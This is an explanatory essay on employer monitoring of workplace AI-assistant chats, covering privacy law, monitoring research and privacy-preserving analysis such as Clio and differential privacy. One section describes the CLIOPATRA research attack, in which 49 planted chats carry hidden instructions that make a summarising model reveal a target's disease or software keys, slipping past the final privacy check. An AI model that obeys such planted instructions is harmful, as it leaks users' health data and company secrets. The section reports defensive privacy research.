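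Most of the chats reviewers read would contain no harmful advice. In the invented firm with 50,000 chats a week, the audit covered 1,034 chats (534 flagged and 500 unflagged), and about 34 were harmful. Reviewers would therefore read about 1,000 harmless chats a week, or roughly 29 for every harmful one. Many would be personal, because a classifier for harmful reinforcement is likely to flag chats about relationships and health.

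Leak controls also intrude on privacy. Microsoft keeps copies of Copilot chats in a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, according to *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026). The municipality of Eindhoven sampled its outgoing data traffic and found that staff had uploaded files to public AI tools. Illingworth (2026) reports in *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* that most of the data came from the municipality's care services and that some of the files were Youth Act documents, which concern help for young people. Anyone who opened those files to assess the leak could have read about families in trouble.

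Once a company has stored messages, it can use them for new purposes. Illingworth describes how BT, the British telecoms company, went through three months of Teams messages after one report of misuse at a contact centre in Dundee, then dismissed two people. Both won unfair dismissal claims, with awards of £26,396 and £31,553. Illingworth knew of no proven case in which an employer had disciplined someone for what they typed into a company AI assistant.

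### European privacy law

Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis for reading its employees' chats. Consent is a weak basis, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. An employer would more likely rely on its legitimate interests. The reading must then be necessary for a real purpose, and the employees' interests must not outweigh the employer's.

Necessity may be the harder condition to meet. An employer can find many faults by testing the assistant with invented cases, so it would struggle to justify reading chats to find the same faults. It would have a better argument for reading chats to detect harmful reinforcement that develops over weeks, which scripted tests are less likely to catch.

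The employer would probably also have to complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks and safeguards, before monitoring began. The GDPR requires one when data use is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and regulators give systematic monitoring of employees as an example.

The GDPR gives health data stronger protection, banning its use unless a specific exception applies, such as the one for occupational medicine. An employee who asks Copilot how to tell her manager about her depression has put health data into the chat. A classifier that labels another employee "possibly suicidal" may create health data about someone who never mentioned an illness. An employer that monitors chats only to learn how well its assistant performs might not qualify for any of the exceptions.

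The leading European case on reading employees' messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. Bogdan Bărbulescu's employer dismissed him after reading messages he had sent from a work account, including some to his fiancée and brother about his health and sex life. The European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) explains that the Romanian courts failed to strike a fair balance between his privacy and the company's interests. Among other things, they hadn't established whether the company had warned him that it might monitor his messages.

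According to Woods (2017), national courts in such cases should consider advance notice, the extent of the monitoring, the reasons for it, whether a less intrusive method existed, the consequences for the employee and the safeguards. The Court distinguished between monitoring the flow of messages and reading their content. A log of when Marta used the assistant is much less intrusive than a transcript of what she asked.

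Bărbulescu's employer had banned personal use of its equipment, but the Court held that an employer's rules can't reduce private social life at work to nothing. Marta's employer therefore can't assume that she lost all privacy by breaking its rules on what to ask the assistant.

Under German law, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect to represent them, before introducing technology to monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. The Federal Labour Court applies this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way, so an assistant that logs chats under employees' names would normally be covered.

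A works council's right to a say over workplace software depends on what the employer can see. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to let a works council block the use of ChatGPT at a company where staff used their own accounts, partly because the employer had no access to the chats.

### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice or way of typing.

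The ban doesn't cover written text. A classifier could legally label Marta angry based on her words under this rule, but not based on her keystrokes. If she spoke to the assistant, inferring anger from her voice would break the rule, though analysing only a transcript presumably wouldn't.

The Commission reads the medical exception narrowly and doesn't extend it to systems that detect burnout or depression at work. So an employer can't use voice analysis to find employees in distress, even if it wants to offer them help.

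The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that it is unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a tool that transcribes meetings. The same uncertainty could apply to an office assistant with a voice mode.

The GDPR still applies to text that falls outside the ban. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The order predated the AI Act and was based on the GDPR. The authority said that employees needed separate consideration because of their subordinate position. It treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, so similar reasoning could apply to typed chats.

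### Monitoring in the United States and Britain

US employers have much more freedom to monitor staff. Federal law restricts intercepting electronic messages, with exceptions for consent and for organisations that provide the messaging service. An employer that tells staff it monitors company systems can usually rely on one of these. Some states, including New York, require written notice. An employer that searched chats for signs of depression could still violate the Americans with Disabilities Act, which limits medical inquiries about employees.

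Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) reports that 26 employees are suing Meta, alleging that it scored their productivity from keystrokes, screen content, messages and email, and used the scores to choose whom to lay off. A federal judge declined to stop the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case.

Britain may tighten its rules on workplace monitoring. According to Illingworth, the government was consulting in September 2026 on three options: a statutory code of practice, a duty to consult unions before using the technology, and guidance with no legal force.

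### Chats as evidence

Stored chats can become evidence in a US lawsuit, because each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. If one of Marta's colleagues sued over her accusation, the colleague's lawyers could ask for the conversation that led to it.

Using AI can become an issue in a dispute even without a log. Illingworth describes a woman who brought a sexual harassment claim in London without a lawyer. Her first language is Greek, and she used ChatGPT to write her witness statement. The other side made that one of their objections to her case. If they had had a log of the chat, they could have argued over which words in the statement were hers.

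Auditing advice also creates a more awkward document, the reviewer's verdict. If a reviewer labels Marta's chat harmful and the company does nothing, her colleagues could argue that it knew about the accusation and left it unchallenged.

A company that knows about a harm may also have a duty to act. In *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), the English Court of Appeal held that an employer can usually assume its staff will withstand the normal pressures of a job unless it knows of a particular problem or vulnerability. A reviewer who reads in a chat that an employee can't cope may give the company that knowledge, and the company could hardly ignore a mention of suicide.

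This gives a cautious legal department a reason not to monitor the advice. But ignorance doesn't fully protect an employer, because courts also ask what a reasonable employer should have known.

### How monitoring changes what people do

In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitoring was associated with more stress, though workers had better attitudes when it was open and less invasive. Much of this research concerns the pace and quantity of work, so it may not apply fully to occasional audits of AI chats.

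Monitoring can also lead people to prioritise whatever their employer measures. In *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, Bussewitz (2026) describes a pharmacist whose managers tracked the length of her appointments and then told her to spend less time with patients. Many had chronic conditions, and some needed an interpreter.

Benjamin Granger, a psychologist at Qualtrics, told Human Resources Director that secret monitoring destroys trust quickly and that rebuilding it takes years. He contrasts secret monitoring with "listening", in which a company tells staff what it collects, reports only general themes and punishes nobody. The distinction is sensible, though Qualtrics benefits from it because it sells software for surveying employees. Staff may still doubt a promise that nobody will use their words against them, especially after layoffs.

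There is little direct evidence on whether monitoring makes people less candid with AI assistants, but it probably does, and that would distort an audit. Suppose the invented firm announces that reviewers will read chats, and half of the 38 harmful conversations a week move to personal accounts. The audit would then find about 17 harmful chats a week instead of about 34, and managers might conclude that the assistant had improved. The same employees would still be getting the same bad advice, and they might also be sharing company data through their personal accounts, so checks on advice could increase leaks through shadow AI.

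### Reporting only large groups

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read the chats. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works in four stages:

1. A language model answers a question about each chat, such as what the user wanted help with, and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar answers and drops any group with too few chats or too few accounts.
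3. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

An analyst might see a group called "help with difficult emails to managers" and the number of chats in it. In a test on 5,000 chats, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final summaries. The system costs only about $49 per 100,000 chats.

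The minimum group size protects people, but it also hides rare harms. If the minimum were 50 chats, Clio would drop the invented firm's 38 harmful chats even if it put them all in one group. It would be much better at finding the outdated leave policy in 1,000 chats, provided somebody asked a question that revealed the mistake.

Privacy also depends on who runs the system and why. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. An employer with a similar tool could presumably do the same.

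Outside researchers have tried the private version of this monitoring. In 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ask their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations each. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in more than half of the conversations it studied. They were most likely to do so when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. The figures don't show whether that guidance was sound.

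Anthropic acknowledges that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying chats. A badly worded question can produce a convincing but false result. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every chat, it will find one, however small. An employer that asked "What was wrong with this advice?" could get an alarming report about a good assistant unless it allowed the answer "nothing".

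Anonymity is harder to protect in small teams. *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats* (Wilkins, 2026) describes Smart Reports, a feature that summarises for managers how a team uses Claude. Managers can also sort the team's AI work by cost and output. Anthropic says it anonymises the sessions, but if a summary for a team of six mentions a return from sick leave, everyone may know whose chat it was.

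Readers can also use subtraction to work out a figure that a system withholds. Anthropic's appendix gives the example of 100 chats, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The one remaining chat must show high frustration, even if the system leaves that category out.

### An attack with 49 planted chats

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed how an attacker could extract private facts from a system like Clio. They attacked their own copy, using invented medical chats mixed with real conversations from a public collection. The attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the target's disease.

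If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker submits 49 chats that mention the known details and contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to name the disease. Clio keeps the group only if the target's chat joins it and brings the total to 50. The minimum is meant to protect the target, but here it helps the attacker confirm that the target's chat is in the group.

In a test with 1,000 other chats, the best version of the attack identified the disease in 39% of cases when Clio used Claude models and 81% when it used Qwen models. A guess based only on the known details was right 22% of the time. With the Claude models, an attacker who answered only when a summary named a disease gave an answer in 17% of cases and was right every time.

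The researchers ran Clio's final privacy check on 163 summaries from which they had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. More than half received the highest possible privacy score.

The attack worked less often in larger collections of chats. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the cautious attacker answered in 26% of cases when the collection held 1,000 chats, but in only 2% when it held 100,000.

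Anthropic considers the attack possible but impractical, because an outsider wouldn't know in advance which question the researchers would ask or which weeks they would study. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from published results, but they identified nobody. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit didn't consider an attacker who plants chats and knows the study's design, such as an outside researcher or a researcher's acquaintance.

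That dispute is about a product with a very large public user base. The attack could be easier within one company, because there are fewer chats and a colleague may know a lot about the target's health. But the 49 planted chats would appear in the company's logs under the attacker's name, unless he used someone else's account.

The method also works on company secrets. Annamalai and colleagues used it to extract software access keys from 56 of 100 invented programming chats. A system for checking advice could therefore become a new source of leaks.

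### Adding noise

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on a model's skill at removing names. The analysis adds random noise so that its results would be almost as likely with or without any one chat. Let *D* and *D′* be two collections that differ by one chat, and let *M* be the randomised analysis. For every set of possible results *E*, the analysis must satisfy

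Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *E*] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one chat can change the probability of a result, and δ (delta) is a very small extra allowance. Ignoring δ, one chat can multiply that probability by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. A result that has a 1% chance without Marta's chat would then have at most about a 2.7% chance with it. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

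Noise matters little for large counts. Suppose the invented firm publishes its weekly number of harmful chats using a standard method with ε at 1. The published number will be within two of the true one about 93% of the time, so 38 might become 37 or 40. But if Marta's team has one harmful chat, the report could easily give zero, one or two. Her manager would learn almost nothing from it, which protects Marta but also prevents anyone from using the report to help her.

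Summaries are harder to protect than counts. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that protects them by using keywords. The system adds noise when it groups the chats and again when it counts how many are in each group. A model then assigns each sampled chat up to five keywords from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each group's summary from the most common keywords alone. Because this model isn't given the chats, it can't repeat a name from one of them.

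The table gives the privacy settings that Liu and colleagues tested. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for every step that uses noise, including choosing the keyword list. "Topics covered" is the share of topics from a run without privacy noise that also appeared in Urania's summaries.

| Setting | Total ε | Most that one chat can multiply a result's probability | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
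| Very low privacy | 17 | About 24 million | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | About 1.2 million | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | About 3,000 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | About 150 | 8% |

These multiples are worst-case limits, and a typical chat would probably reveal far less. But the settings that kept most topics guaranteed very little privacy, and the strictest lost more than nine topics in ten. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics disappeared, which is a serious drawback for an employer looking for unusual harms.

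The guarantee also applies per chat rather than per person. If the manager who wants a second warehouse has ten chats about it, the limit for all of them together is ten times ε. With ε at 1 for each chat, the maximum factor by which a probability can change rises from about 2.7 to about 22,000.

Noise makes attacks less reliable. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania with ε at 25, the cautious attacker was right in 15 to 51% of the cases it answered, depending on the model. With less noise, at an ε of 50, it was right in 58 to 100%.

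Google has since used Urania to study how people generate and edit images (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026). Researchers are also developing alternatives. *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods with strict privacy guarantees and leaves out others, most of which can't maintain the guarantee throughout the process.

### Hidden names and private warnings

Employers can also hide the names of the people whose chats they review. Communication Compliance, Microsoft's tool for reviewing staff messages, replaces usernames with pseudonyms by default and shows flagged messages only to people with certain roles. But those reviewers see the full text. Marta's message mentions two colleagues and one of her clients, so anyone who knew her team could probably guess who wrote it.

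A pseudonym can also be reversed, and the employer may want that, because if a chat suggests that someone is in danger, a reviewer can't help without finding out who wrote it. As long as the employer can link the chat to a person, the GDPR still treats it as personal data.

Another option is a warning that only the user sees. Software could detect when the assistant's advice treats a serious accusation as true on thin evidence, and show Marta a note: "This advice is based only on your side. What else could explain the silence?" She could then reconsider before sending the email.

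False alarms might be tolerable. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the invented firm's harmless chats, its 5,000 employees would see about 500 unnecessary warnings a week, or about one per employee every ten weeks. Employees might learn to ignore the warnings, as people do with other pop-up messages. The employer would learn nothing about how often its assistant gives bad advice or how to correct it.

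### Four ways to monitor advice

| Design | What it can detect | Who sees the text | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer review | Individual harmful chats, and long patterns if reviewers read whole histories | The employer's reviewers | The employer, which could help the employee or discipline them |
| Provider-side aggregates | Common faults and their approximate rates | Normally only software | The provider can change the model, and the employer can correct its documents |
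| User-only warnings | Faults that a classifier recognises during the chat | The user and the software | Only the user |
| Independent reviewer | Individual harmful chats, and error rates in a sample | A reviewer outside the company | The reviewer can contact the user, and the employer can fix general faults |

Employer review detects the most, but it also gives the most information to the organisation that sets the employee's pay and can dismiss them. Aggregate analysis by the AI provider avoids this and is suited to finding common faults, but Anthropic's pilot excluded business customers, so it provides no figures for workplace chats.

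An independent reviewer could work much like a company doctor, who tells an employer whether someone is fit for work without disclosing the diagnosis. The employer and the works council could choose the reviewer together. The reviewer would read a sample of whole conversations, report how often the assistant went wrong and describe the faults in general terms. The contract would have to specify when the reviewer may break confidentiality, for example to save a life.

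The reviewer would also need to be free to report bad news. Anthropic's contracts with its outside researchers are a useful model, because they let the company object on grounds such as privacy and accuracy but not because a finding is embarrassing. An outsider would still know less about the work. The reviewer could recognise the problem in Marta's chat but would need the company's documents to notice an outdated leave policy.

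### The case for reading no chats

An employer could decide not to monitor advice at all, because the intrusion is certain while the benefit depends on weak classifiers and on reviewers who may disagree. Staff also have legitimate reasons to keep their employer from seeing some questions, such as whether the company underpays them, how to report a manager or whether to join a union. If they think someone will read the chat, they may not ask, and would then miss good advice as well as bad.

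Monitoring tools can leak data themselves. An investigation by three universities, reported by Bussewitz, found that some of the most common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other data with hundreds of outside companies without clearly saying so. A leak would be particularly damaging if it exposed an archive of chats in which reviewers had marked the most troubled employees.

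An employer that reads no chats can still test the assistant with invented cases, check important work before it goes out and give staff an easy way to report bad answers. The best objection to leaving chats unread is that some people come to serious harm, and the company won't find them. It loses the chance to find a chat like Marta's, which she would never report because she liked the answer. But that chance was already small, since auditing 500 of 50,000 chats at random has a 1% chance of including hers.
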